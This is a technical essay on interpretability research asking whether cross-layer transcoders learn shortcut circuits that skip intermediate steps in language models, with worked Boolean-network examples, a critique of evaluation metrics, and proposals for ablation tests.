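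$$\tanh(\sqrt{3}) - \tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.94 - 0.89 = 0.05$$

A separate layer-1 feature that writes i would increase the sparsity penalty by tanh(1), or about 0.76, which is 15 times as much. The square root accounts for a factor of about three, because the norm grows by 0.32, while a separate feature would have a norm of 1. The rest comes from tanh flattening as the norm grows.

The exact ratio depends on $c$. When $c$ is large, nearly every active feature adds about 1 to the penalty, so the penalty becomes a count of active features and extra writes don't increase it. When $c$ is small, tanh is almost a straight line, and the only remaining reduction in the penalty comes from the square root. Both solutions have zero error, and the lookup table has a lower penalty than the true circuit at every positive value of $c$ and $\lambda$, so the training objective for this network is lower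 for the wrong mechanism.

Lange and colleagues trained their CLT on standardized data, for which these sums don't hold exactly, and it learned a different lookup table. Training also proceeds by small adjustments, so it may not reach the solution with the lowest loss, but here it still ended at a solution that skips the second layer.

### Doesn't a shallow network need many more units?

A natural objection to this argument is that training should favor the real circuit if shortcuts take many more features. A CLT that skips steps is in effect a wide, shallow network. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one wide layer can approximate a deep one as closely as desired, but it may need far more units to do so.

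Lange and colleagues accept this in principle, but reply that a CLT already needs active features in its first layer to predict that layer's output, and that giving those features more decoders adds almost no training penalty. They therefore expect at least some of the computation to move into early features.

The reply is right about the penalty, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The penalty depends on how many features are active at once, while the objection is about how many features the dictionary must contain, and reducing one can increase the other. In the larger version of the Boolean network, which checks $n$ pairs, about $n/2$ of the $2n + 1$ neurons are active on an average input. A complete lookup table never has more than one feature active, but it needs $4^n - 2^n$ features.

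| Pairs | Neurons in the true circuit | Active per input | Features in the lookup table | Active per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1.25 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 11 | 2.53 | 992 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 21 | 5.00 | 1,047,552 | 1.00 |

With 10 pairs, the table would use a tenth of the features in the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model, for one small function. The smaller shortcut, which replaces only the final neuron, would save very little, at most about 0.001 active features per input, because that neuron is active on only one input in 1,024. The objection should hold in cases like this, with many possible inputs, varied combinations that are about equally common, and few spare features in the dictionary. It is much weaker where a few combinations recur often, because the savings on each one add up.

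Features do seem to be scarce in practice. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained share of the MLP outputs by about 11%. With 32,768 features per layer, 27% remained unexplained. In such a CLT, a feature that handles one case of a lookup table could instead have reduced the error somewhere else.

But scarcity also favors features that write to many places. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reason that a feature shared by two models reduces the error in both, so training prioritizes shared features when features are limited. In their test on synthetic data, when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 real ones, the features exclusive to one model became active more often than the shared ones. They interpret this as a sign that an exclusive feature has to encode more to be learned. With 4,096 features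 for 450 real ones, the difference disappeared. By the same reasoning, a shortage of features in a CLT should favor the early layers, because their features can reduce the error at every later layer, while a feature in the last layer can reduce it at only one. A small dictionary thus makes large lookup tables impractical but early features more valuable, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

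### How strong is the incentive in a large CLT?

The arithmetic proves that the incentive exists, but not that it dominates in a CLT for a language model, where both the shortcut and the real circuit have some error. A shortcut with a lower sparsity penalty but slightly worse reconstruction can have a higher total loss, depending on $\lambda$ and on how well the dictionary can represent the intermediate feature.

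The CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues give some idea of how reconstruction is divided between early and later features, because their version of TopK sets one budget of 360 active features per token for the whole model and lets training divide it among the layers. Most of the layers from 10 to 22 have 12 to 14 active features each, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16, whereas the first few layers would have used most of the budget if early features were doing most of the reconstruction. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of active features in a layer has a correlation of 0.85 with how hard that layer is to reconstruct, as measured by the error of a CLT with ten active features in every layer.

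The pattern does not hold at either end of the model. Layer 3 has 13.8 active features although the early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer has only 0.90. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both to the lightly penalized cross-layer writes that Lange and colleagues describe. They also trained a JumpReLU CLT with a penalty on the number of active features. Its profile was similar but varied more, from 1.35 to 28.49 features per layer.

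Writes that add little to the training penalty therefore appear to shift some work toward the early layers, but they don't leave the middle layers without active features, as they did layer 1 of the Boolean network. The number of real steps missing is a separate question, because a middle layer can have a dozen active features and still lack the one the model uses.

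## Why can accurate reconstruction not rule a shortcut out?

A CLT with a shortcut circuit can have zero reconstruction error, because the error depends only on what the CLT predicts and not on where the prediction came from. The Boolean network is one example of this general problem, which more training data doesn't remove.

### Two routes to the same value

Suppose again that a model computes an intermediate feature B from inputs A, and then a final feature C from B. Write the first step as $B = f(A)$ and the second as $C = g(B)$. A transcoder that copies the model predicts C by computing $g(B)$, while one with a shortcut uses some other function, $h(A)$. In both cases this circuit contributes

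$$\|\hat{B} - B\|^2 + \|\hat{C} - C\|^2$$

to the reconstruction error. The sum is zero for an exact copy. It is also zero for the shortcut if the shortcut predicts B correctly and $h(A) = g(f(A))$ on every training input. In the Boolean network, $f$ stands for the neurons e to h, $g$ for the neuron i, and $h$ for the sum of the four hand-built shortcut features.

More varied text makes a large lookup table harder to learn, but it can't distinguish between two routes that both fit, because B always equals $f(A)$ unless someone intervenes on the model. Similarly, when two predictors in a regression always rise and fall together, the data show that the pair predicts the outcome but not which of the two matters.

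Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's, and might therefore fail on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that training on broad data and reconstructing every layer, instead of only the final output, makes this less likely. Since neither gives a guarantee, they check the mechanism afterwards by perturbing features.

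Other ways of finding circuits have a similar problem. For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behavior, and several interpretations of a single circuit. Several algorithms could also match the same network's internal states under causal tests, so interventions don't automatically settle which explanation is correct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are also non-unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Both papers concern circuits made from a network's own parts, and the second leaves open whether circuits made of sparse features have the same problem.

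Addition may be a case where transcoders describe a real model's behavior correctly but its method less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their collaborators point out that attribution graphs for the same task instead show lookup-table features for particular combinations of inputs. They suspect that transcoders "shatter" the geometry because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. Ameisen and colleagues see less of a conflict, since they view the CLT features as high-precision and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method.

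### How much does matching every layer help?

The best reason to trust a transcoder is that it has to match the model at every layer. Olah argues that this leaves little room for a different mechanism, because each transcoder step has only one nonlinearity and has to predict the model's true residual stream. He compares this to sorting, where two algorithms are probably the same if they must have the same numbers in memory after every step.

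Bubble sort and selection sort both turn the list 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, but they take different steps. Bubble sort swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order, so it goes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 first. Selection sort moves the smallest remaining number to the front, so it only has to swap the 3 and the 1. The intermediate states distinguish the two algorithms on this list, but not on every list. Starting from 3, 1, 2, both go through 1, 3, 2 and then reach 1, 2, 3.

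The comparison holds fairly well for a PLT, because it can't move a layer's work to an earlier layer. But it can still go wrong within a layer, as Olah's absolute-value example shows, and its features can read A instead of B. So an active feature in the right layer doesn't prove that the PLT has the right step.

A CLT is more like a program that reads the list 3, 2, 1 once, finds the whole sequence of states in a table, and prints 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. Its output matches bubble sort's memory after every swap, but it never compares two numbers. Olah's argument works only if each step must start from the state before it, and the cross-layer decoders remove that requirement. In Ameisen and colleagues' 17-layer CLT, one nonlinear step can replace as many as 17 in the model. Matching every layer ensures that the CLT predicts B, but not that any later feature reads it.

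Matching intermediate states rules out some wrong paths. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) inserted three kinds of SAE into the sixth layer of GPT-2 small and left the rest of the model unchanged. The first kind was trained in the usual way, to reconstruct the activations at that layer. The second was trained only to preserve the model's final output, by minimizing the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The third was trained to preserve the final output and also reconstruct the activations in later layers.

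| What training rewards, besides sparsity | Active features per token | Increase in the model's loss | Error in later layers | Similar features from another random start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 0.145 | low | yes |
| Final output only | 27.5 | 0.144 | much higher | no |
| Final output and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | low | yes |

The SAEs trained only on the final output preserved the model's performance with less than half as many active features as the usual SAEs. But the activations in later layers were far from the originals. Braun and colleagues interpret this as the computation taking a different path through those layers. Retraining from another random start also gave quite different features, so there seem to be many ways to reach the same output. Adding the later activations to the training objective fixed most of this, but required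 about nine more active features.

This supports Ameisen and colleagues' decision to reconstruct every layer, but the support is weaker for CLTs. In Braun and colleagues' experiment, the model's own later layers still computed their outputs, using only what the SAE passed on. A CLT also replaces the later MLPs, and can supply their outputs from the first layer.

### Inputs on which the two routes disagree

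Two functions that match on all the training data can still differ on other inputs. On the earlier test input, (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1), the Boolean network gives i = 1 and the hand-built shortcut gives 0.

Such inputs are easy to find outside the training range. If all four values lie between −2 and 2, the network and the shortcut disagree only when one of |a − b| and |c − d| is greater than 2 and the other is less than 1, and never by more than 1. They disagree on about 22% of inputs drawn at random from that range.

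In the discussion under *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the reader who wanted to see wrong outputs on non-binary inputs also proposed checking whether the PLT does better on them. This check would distinguish a PLT that copies the neuron i, which gives 1 on the input above, from one whose second layer contains the same lookup table, which gives 0. Lange suggested that similar tests might be possible in real language models. He also saw a possible connection to his group's unexplained finding that CLTs failed on memorized sequences, which should be the simplest.

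Lange's multiplication example also helps with the disagreement over whether faithfulness means more than correct predictions on new inputs. A machine can multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school, and both give the same answer for every input. But if someone stops the machine halfway and changes a number in its memory, the two methods will generally give different answers. Lange's stricter definition therefore has testable consequences, provided a test may change the machine's internal state as well as its input. If such a change counts as a new situation to predict, the two sides have little left to disagree about.

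Testing only unfamiliar inputs has two further weaknesses in a language model. First, the input has to be text, so a tester can't set a token to a value like 1.5, and the combination of internal values that would expose a shortcut may not occur for any text. Second, a wrong prediction on unusual text would show that the CLT is inaccurate there, but not that it skips a step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a malware request written with scrambled capitals and letters, which Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words in the prompt's attribution graph are error nodes, so the graph can't show where the refusal came from. They find this unsurprising because the text is so unlike ordinary prompts.

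### Replacement and completeness scores

Researchers often judge attribution graphs by two scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. Both compare how much of a graph's influence comes from features with how much comes from error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

To calculate the replacement and completeness scores, one takes the absolute value of each edge weight and rescales the weights into each node to sum to 1. A random walk then starts at the output and repeatedly steps back along an incoming edge, chosen with probability equal to its weight. Tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so the walk always ends at one or the other. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at a token. The completeness score, which is more lenient, is the average share of a node's incoming weight that does not come from error nodes, counting nodes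 with more influence on the output more heavily.

Neither calculation compares the graph's steps with the model's. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) classifies the two scores as sufficiency metrics, and Ameisen and colleagues evaluate sufficiency separately from mechanistic faithfulness. In the Boolean network, the CLT that never uses its second layer has zero reconstruction error, so its error nodes have no influence and it would get a perfect 1 on both scores.

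When a graph has error nodes, skipping a step can even raise its replacement score. Suppose the true path runs from a token to B, then to C, then to the output, and B, C and the output each get 10% of their incoming weight from an error node. The completeness score is 0.9 and the replacement score is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. If the transcoder skips B and goes directly from the token to C, and C and the output each still get 10% of their incoming weight from an error node, completeness stays at 0.9 but the replacement score rises to $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

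This matters for the comparison between CLTs and PLTs. For their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues give the following scores for dictionaries with 10 million features in total:

| | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The CLT scores much higher than the PLTs on replacement but only slightly higher on completeness, as one would expect if its main advantage were shorter paths. A rough calculation supports this. The reported average path length is 2.3 for CLTs and 3.7 for PLTs, and raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. The calculation ignores variation between paths and prompts, so the close match may be partly luck. But it suggests that the CLT explains each node only slightly better than the PLTs do, and gets most of its lead from having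 fewer nodes along each path. The shorter paths may come from merging copies of the same feature or from leaving out real steps, and the scores are the same in both cases.

CLTs mostly lost their advantage over PLTs when Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness directly. The researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects on later layers. The directions of these effects matched about as well for PLTs as for CLTs. Larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error but appeared slightly less faithful.

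The number of active features also affects the replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues compared CLTs for Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts. Their JumpReLU CLT left 32% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, while a TopK version with a fixed number of active features in every layer left 28%. The JumpReLU CLT still had the higher replacement score, 0.589 compared with 0.577. They attribute this to the JumpReLU CLT having more active features per token (452, compared with 360), which gives influence more paths through features.

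### Agreement on the final output

One could also judge a replacement model by whether it predicts the same next token as the original. This is stricter in one respect, because errors can build up from layer to layer, but it constrains the mechanism even less than reconstruction does, as Braun and colleagues' SAEs show.

The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues includes an attempt to train transcoders for this kind of agreement. Shabalin, Piotrowski and their co-authors took PLTs for GPT-2 with skip connections, which are extra linear routes from a layer's input to its output. They put all the transcoders into the model at once and fine-tuned them to lower both the KL divergence from the original model's output and the reconstruction error. They hoped this would preserve more of the structure the model computes with and make error nodes less important.

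| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original's output | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance in the MLP outputs | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The replacement model's output moved much closer to the original's, while the reconstruction error hardly changed and the replacement score fell slightly. A large gain in output agreement therefore need not improve the graph. The transcoders may have learned to compensate for one another's errors, which would improve the final output without making any single layer more accurate, but the report doesn't test this. The researchers suggest that they may have given reconstruction too little weight. The 0.018 drop in replacement score is small and comes from one experiment, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning harms circuits.

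Two methods can also rank in opposite orders on output agreement and reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders for Google's open Gemma 3 4B model with the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons in each layer and setting the rest to zero. This gave a poor replacement model at first. After they trained a single linear map to correct each layer's output, the replacement's KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, although its reconstruction error stayed substantially higher. The map had an advantage because they trained it partly to lower KL divergence, which ordinary transcoder training does not do. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behavior.

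They also compared the transcoders' Jacobians with those of the MLPs. A Jacobian describes how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input, so it can differ between two layers that give the same output on the same text. In layer 22, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means they are proportional. Some mismatch is normal even for a good transcoder. Olah expects superposition to blur the model's own Jacobian, because neurons that help represent one feature also respond to others. A value of 0.3 therefore doesn't prove that the transcoder has the wrong mechanism, but it is low for a tool that researchers use to predict the effects of changes inside the model.

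## How does a skipped step differ from a repeated feature merged into one?

A model often writes the same feature at several layers, and a CLT can represent all of those writes with a single feature, which usually makes a circuit easier to read. Skipping a step means leaving out an intermediate result that the model used to compute something else. Both shorten the paths in an attribution graph, and Ameisen and colleagues chose CLTs partly for that reason, so a short path alone doesn't mean that something went wrong.

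"Circuit Tracing" measures a path from a token to the output by its number of edges, and its averages give more weight to paths with more influence. A direct edge has length 1, and a path through one feature has length 2. For an 18-layer model, the paper reports an average of 2.3 for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same total number of features. It presents these averages alongside graphs of a single prompt, an analogy about capital cities. The average CLT path passes through little more than one feature, while a path from the token "Dallas" through features for Dallas, Texas and "say Austin" has length 4. Many predictions need no such chain, so a low average doesn't show that CLTs miss the chains that exist. It also doesn't show whether the CLT shortened its paths by merging duplicate features or by dropping real steps.

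### What the later layer reads

In their 2024 work on crosscoders, Lindsey and colleagues point out that two neighboring layers are almost parallel branches, because each adds its output to the same stream. Leaving out attention, the second layer's output is

$$y^{2} = \text{MLP}^{(2)}\big(x^{1} + y^{1}\big)$$

where $x^{1}$ is what the first layer read and $y^{1}$ is what it wrote. The second layer can read everything the first one could, and $y^{1}$ as well. Whether merging is harmful depends on what the second layer does with $y^{1}$.

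If the second layer ignores the first layer's output, $y^{1}$, the two layers work in parallel on the same input, like one wide MLP. This is cross-layer superposition in the strict sense. Lindsey and colleagues consider it natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps. One CLT feature can then describe what both layers do without losing any intermediate feature.

In amplification, the second layer reads a feature F that the first layer wrote, and writes more of it. In transformation, it reads F and writes a different feature G, as when Dallas features activate Texas features. Suppose the first layer writes F with strength 1, the second layer writes F or G with strength 0.5, and we then delete F from the residual stream between the layers.

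| | Second layer normally writes | Second layer writes after the deletion | CLT feature reading at the first layer still predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | 0.5 of F | 0.5 of F | 0.5 of F |
| Amplification | 0.5 of F | nothing | 0.5 of F |
| Transformation | 0.5 of G | nothing | 0.5 of G |

The CLT's prediction stays the same because its feature read the input before the deletion. Cutting the connection between layers this way distinguishes parallel work from amplification and transformation, but not those two from each other.

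Merging an amplified feature hides the second layer's dependence on the first. If an experimenter switches off the merged feature completely, the prediction still holds, because the feature's later write disappears too, as it would in the model. The prediction is wrong only when something changes F between the first layer and the second. Merging is worse when the model transforms F into G, because a circuit is supposed to show that G comes from F.

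The difference also affects experiments that add a feature to the model. If someone adds F with strength 1 at the first layer, an amplifying second layer contributes another 0.5 by itself. Adding the CLT's 0.5 at the second layer as well brings the total to 2 instead of the correct 1.5. With parallel layers, the same procedure would give 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed.

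### Why a model repeats itself

Amplification is probably common. In many models, the residual stream vector grows exponentially in length from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues observed this in their 18-layer model too. Before a layer reads the stream, normalization divides it by a number that grows with its length, so a feature written only once fades as later layers write more. To keep a feature readable, the model must keep writing it. Heimersheim and Turner conjecture that models use this fading to make room for new information without deleting the old.

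Lindsey and colleagues found in 2024 that most of their crosscoder features peak at one layer and often weaken only gradually on either side. They note that cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but so could one layer producing a feature and the next amplifying it. The pattern therefore doesn't show how much of the repetition is amplification and how much is parallel work.

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is Denmark, shows a benefit and a possible drawback of merging. The PLT graph has a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT merges them all into features at layer 1.

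Ameisen and colleagues argue that the CLT's version is simpler, because nobody has to find the duplicates and group them afterwards. They also argue that it is less fragile, because a PLT path breaks wherever one layer's transcoder lacks the feature, and researchers can't trace it back any further. If each of seven layers had a 90% chance of containing the Copenhagen feature, the whole path would be intact only 48% of the time.

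But they also warn that a CLT's causal structure differs from the model's, which increases the risk that its mechanisms differ too. In the Copenhagen example, a set of Copenhagen features activates a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction, because a Copenhagen feature that reads at layer 1 can't respond to a Denmark feature that appears later. If the model has this loop, suppressing Denmark partway through would weaken the later Copenhagen signal in the model but not in the CLT.

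Ameisen and colleagues call the CLT unfaithful here only to the extent that the model has this loop, which it might not. Denmark features are usually active when Copenhagen features are, so a PLT could have learned to read one where the model reads the other. Still, the example shows that merging can do more than remove duplicates. Replacing seven Copenhagen features with one is defensible as long as nothing else acts on them along the way, but in the PLT graph other features do act on them.

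### Does a new direction mean a new feature?

Lange and colleagues propose a way to tell a real step from a repeated feature. If an early layer writes in a direction largely orthogonal to the feature that a later layer outputs, they argue, the early layer has computed a distinct intermediate feature that the later layer transforms, rather than just amplifying the output feature. They call this "unambiguous evidence" of a multi-step circuit.

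The test works on the Boolean network, where each intermediate value has its own direction. In a language model, however, a single feature can change direction from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues (2024) found that the directions of most crosscoder features are much more stable than chance but still drift substantially, even across layers where the feature remains strong. One of their example features persists through the whole model while its direction changes rapidly.

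*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured this rotation for 493 concept-model pairs across 29 architectures. For each pair, it calculated the cosine similarity between the concept's direction at the start and at the end of the layers in which the model assembles the concept. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. The mean was 0.285, and 15.4% of the pairs were below 0.1. Anyone who took near-orthogonality as proof of a new feature would therefore count many concepts twice.

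Some of these rotations may be real computation, though. A concept could start out as several features for particular words and end up as one abstract feature, in which case the two directions do belong to different features. "Largely orthogonal" also needs a threshold. The cosine similarity of two random vectors with 2,000 entries typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so even 0.1 would be more alignment than expected by chance.

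The test can also make the opposite error. Superposition allows features to overlap, and related concepts such as Copenhagen and Denmark may well have similar directions. A layer that turns one into the other could then appear to be only amplifying a single feature.

It may help to compare when two features are active instead of comparing their directions. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder whose features read the residual stream before an MLP to reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, those present in both places, and those the MLP newly computed. The new features were often more abstract than their inputs. For example, one responded to words for uniqueness in general, while its inputs responded to particular words such as "special" or "exceptional". Features present in both places had only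 weakly related directions before and after the MLP, which suggests that MLPs change the direction of many features but otherwise pass them along unchanged.

By this standard, e and i in the Boolean network are different features, because each is active on four inputs but they share only two. Lange and colleagues reason similarly about a feature for lists of verbs, which they found while studying a software license. They would accept a CLT merging it into a license feature only if the verb-list feature were active in no other context. Comparing activity can't settle every case either, since two features that always occur together in the data look like one, but it does allow for a feature that rotates.

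### When the model takes the direct route itself

The model itself may also have a short path. Lindsey and colleagues believe Haiku has one for the Dallas prompt. Their graph has a direct edge from the Dallas features to features that promote the answer Austin, in addition to the route through Texas.

Their interventions give good evidence for the two-step route. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened those for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unaffected. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. But they inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which is a stronger intervention than setting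 them to zero. This can override a weaker direct route, so neither these tests nor the swap of Texas for California measures how much the direct route contributed to the original answer.

Researchers have also found the Texas step without transcoders, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the CLT. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced such questions through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and found separate groups of neurons for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital. In Gemma-3-4B-it, *MicroLens* (2026) could read Texas from the residual stream at the word Dallas from layer 7 onward, and replacing it there with California again produced Sacramento. The same swap at the last token in layer 25 made the model name a state instead. The model's errors also suggest that it works in steps, because in most of them it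 gave the intermediate answer, such as Florida when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

A question that takes a person two steps may take a model only one. *REALHOP* (2026) distinguishes steps that are conceptually necessary from those that a model needs to give the right answer. A model can skip a step by memorizing an association. For example, when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might answer "United States" because her name often appears near those words. To exclude such cases, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) removes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

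Earlier studies had found two-step reasoning in some kinds of questions but not others. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) found that models used the two-step route on more than 80% of prompts for certain types of relation, but on average the evidence was substantial only for the first step. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) described previous results as mixed and inconclusive on whether models reason better aloud than silently.

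Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, help explain the mixture. They gave Llama 3 (3B) two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish, or going from a film to its director and then to the director's birth year. They considered only examples where the model got each step right separately and also got the combined answer right. They then looked for the intermediate answer in the residual stream using the logit lens, which converts the stream at any layer into a ranking of possible next words.

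The antonym showed up clearly before its translation in the Spanish task, but the director never showed up clearly in the film task. In 82% of examples, the intermediate answer either ranked first or second at some layer or never reached the top ten. The model was more likely to go directly to the answer on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input word's representation closely approximated the answer's representation. This relationship accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. Accuracy was only weakly related to which mechanism the model used, so going directly to the answer wasn't a sign of failure.

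Failing to find an intermediate answer with the logit lens is weaker evidence than finding one, because the answer could be present in a form that the lens can't decode. On the Dallas prompt, *MicroLens* found Texas at layer 7 with a different decoding method, while the logit lens detected it only at layer 22. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method and with interventions, so the logit lens's limitations probably don't explain the whole pattern.

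*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found an even larger gap between the facts a model can recall and those it has available midway through a question. The researchers used 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, all of which Qwen2.5-7B could recall. After "was written by", the logit lens ranked the author in the top ten for 78% of the works. At the corresponding point in "The person who wrote … died in", it did so for at most 0.1% at every layer from 8 to 26. Inserting the model's own representation of the author there raised accuracy on two-step questions from 27% to 39%, so the model probably did not always have the author in a usable form already. For the questions it answered correctly without help, the author may have been present in a form the lens missed, or the model may have skipped that step.

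Even when a model correctly retrieves an intermediate answer, later layers often don't use it, according to earlier work reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). Some final answers don't depend on the intermediate answer at all. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* replaced the starting point of a question with one that had a different intermediate answer, and the unmodified model still gave its original answer 7.9% of the time.

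Two-step reasoning may also be rare in the small models on which researchers usually test transcoders. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that most models trained under controlled conditions did little better than guessing when they could find a birth year only through another person, even though they recalled single facts almost perfectly. Two-step reasoning began to appear only in the largest runs, which used 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Gemma's success with Dallas shows that a smaller model can do it for some facts. But a one-hop graph for a small model may still be complete, because the model may never have learned the second step.

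A direct path from a film to a birth year would therefore probably be accurate in a graph of Llama 3 (3B), while a direct path from a word to the Spanish for its opposite would probably be a shortcut circuit. Where a model uses both routes, as Haiku seems to for Dallas, a CLT's direct path can be partly accurate. Suppose 30% of the influence on the answer "Austin" bypasses "Texas" in the model, but 60% bypasses it in the CLT. Half of the CLT's direct influence would then be real, and the other half would skip a step that the model takes. Checking this would require measuring how much the model's own answer depends on "Texas".

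## Which ablations reveal a skipped step?

An ablation can reveal a skipped step only if it changes the intermediate feature and leaves that feature's inputs unchanged. The model and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with a shortcut should then give different results.

### The basic test

Suppose again that the model computes B from inputs A, and then C from B. The test needs a candidate for B from somewhere other than the CLT, because a CLT with a shortcut may have no separate feature for B. The candidate could be a PLT feature, a group of neurons, or a direction found by a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations. The rest goes as follows:

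1. Run the original model on a prompt where B is active, and record C and the scores of the likely next tokens.
2. Run it again with B removed from the residual stream after the layer that writes it, and record the same things.
3. Give the CLT the same altered stream. Features that read the stream before the removal keep their values, and features that read it afterwards get new ones.
4. Compare the change in C in the model with the change the CLT predicts.

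For an attribution graph, step 3 means following the paths from B to C. If there are none, the graph predicts no change. Step 2 has to use the original model because, as *DifFRACT* points out, a graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict the model it describes.

The candidate may be wrong, because a probe can pick up information the model never uses and a PLT can have features with no counterpart in the model. The ablation helps guard against both errors, since removing something the model doesn't use shouldn't affect C.

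On the Boolean network, the input (1, −1, 1, −1) makes e, g and i all 1. Deleting e gives i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The hand-built shortcut reads only a, b, c and d, which haven't changed, so its feature for this input is still ReLU(2 + 2 − 3) = 1 and it still predicts i = 1. A PLT that copies neuron i predicts 0, which is correct.

The same deletion reveals nothing on (1, −1, 1, 1), because i is already 0. The experimenter has to set g to 1 instead, which raises i to 1 in the network while the shortcut still predicts 0. When neither XOR is true, i changes only if the experimenter sets both e and g to 1.

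Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that if a component needs both of two inputs, breaking either one has an effect, but restoring only one in a broken run does nothing. If either input is enough, breaking only one does nothing, but restoring either one in a broken run has an effect. Ablations can therefore miss a step for which the model has a substitute.

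### Cutting only the handoff

Deleting a whole neuron leaves some ambiguity. Deleting neuron i removes the value i, but that value would also disappear if layer 1 had computed it directly from a to d. Deleting e removes it from everything downstream, so in a larger model, a change in the output could mean that the next layer depended on e or that some later layer used e directly.

Lange and colleagues therefore recommend ablating the interaction between the layers. Handoff ablation removes what one layer passes to a particular later layer and leaves the rest of the first layer's output in place. For two neighboring layers, without attention,

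$$y^{2}_{\text{cut}} = \text{MLP}^{(2)}\big(x^{1} + y^{1} - B\big), \qquad x^{3}_{\text{cut}} = x^{1} + y^{1} + y^{2}_{\text{cut}}$$

where $x^{1}$ is what the first layer reads, $y^{1}$ is what it writes, and $B$ is the part of $y^{1}$ under test. The second layer never sees $B$, but $B$ is still in the stream that the third layer reads.

If we cut e's handoff on the input above, the final stream still contains e = 1, but i is 0. Cutting all four handoffs makes i zero on every input, so the network outputs false for every expression. It is still right on 12 of the 16 inputs, but this 75% accuracy badly understates the damage, so it is better to measure C on inputs where it is normally active.

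Path patching is the more general technique, in which a change reaches only one chosen component instead of everything downstream. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing mediation, where a component affects the output only through a second component, from amplification, where it also affects the output directly. The two look identical when one changes a whole component.

In the earlier examples of parallel computation, amplification and transformation, the first layer writes 1 of F. The second layer writes 0.5 of F in the first two cases and 0.5 of G in the third. The table shows how much a later layer receives if it reads F in the first two cases and G in the third.

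| | Normally | F removed for every layer | F hidden from the second layer only | First layer's F hidden from the later layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel computation | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Amplification | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Transformation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Hiding F from the second layer separates all three cases, but amplification loses a third of its signal, so the result is a matter of degree. If the second layer writes $k$ times as much F as it reads, the loss is $k/(1+k)$. That is 67% for $k = 2$ and 90% for $k = 9$, which would be hard to distinguish from a transformation in noisy data. The last column helps distinguish them, because a transformation loses nothing when the later layer can't read the first layer's F.

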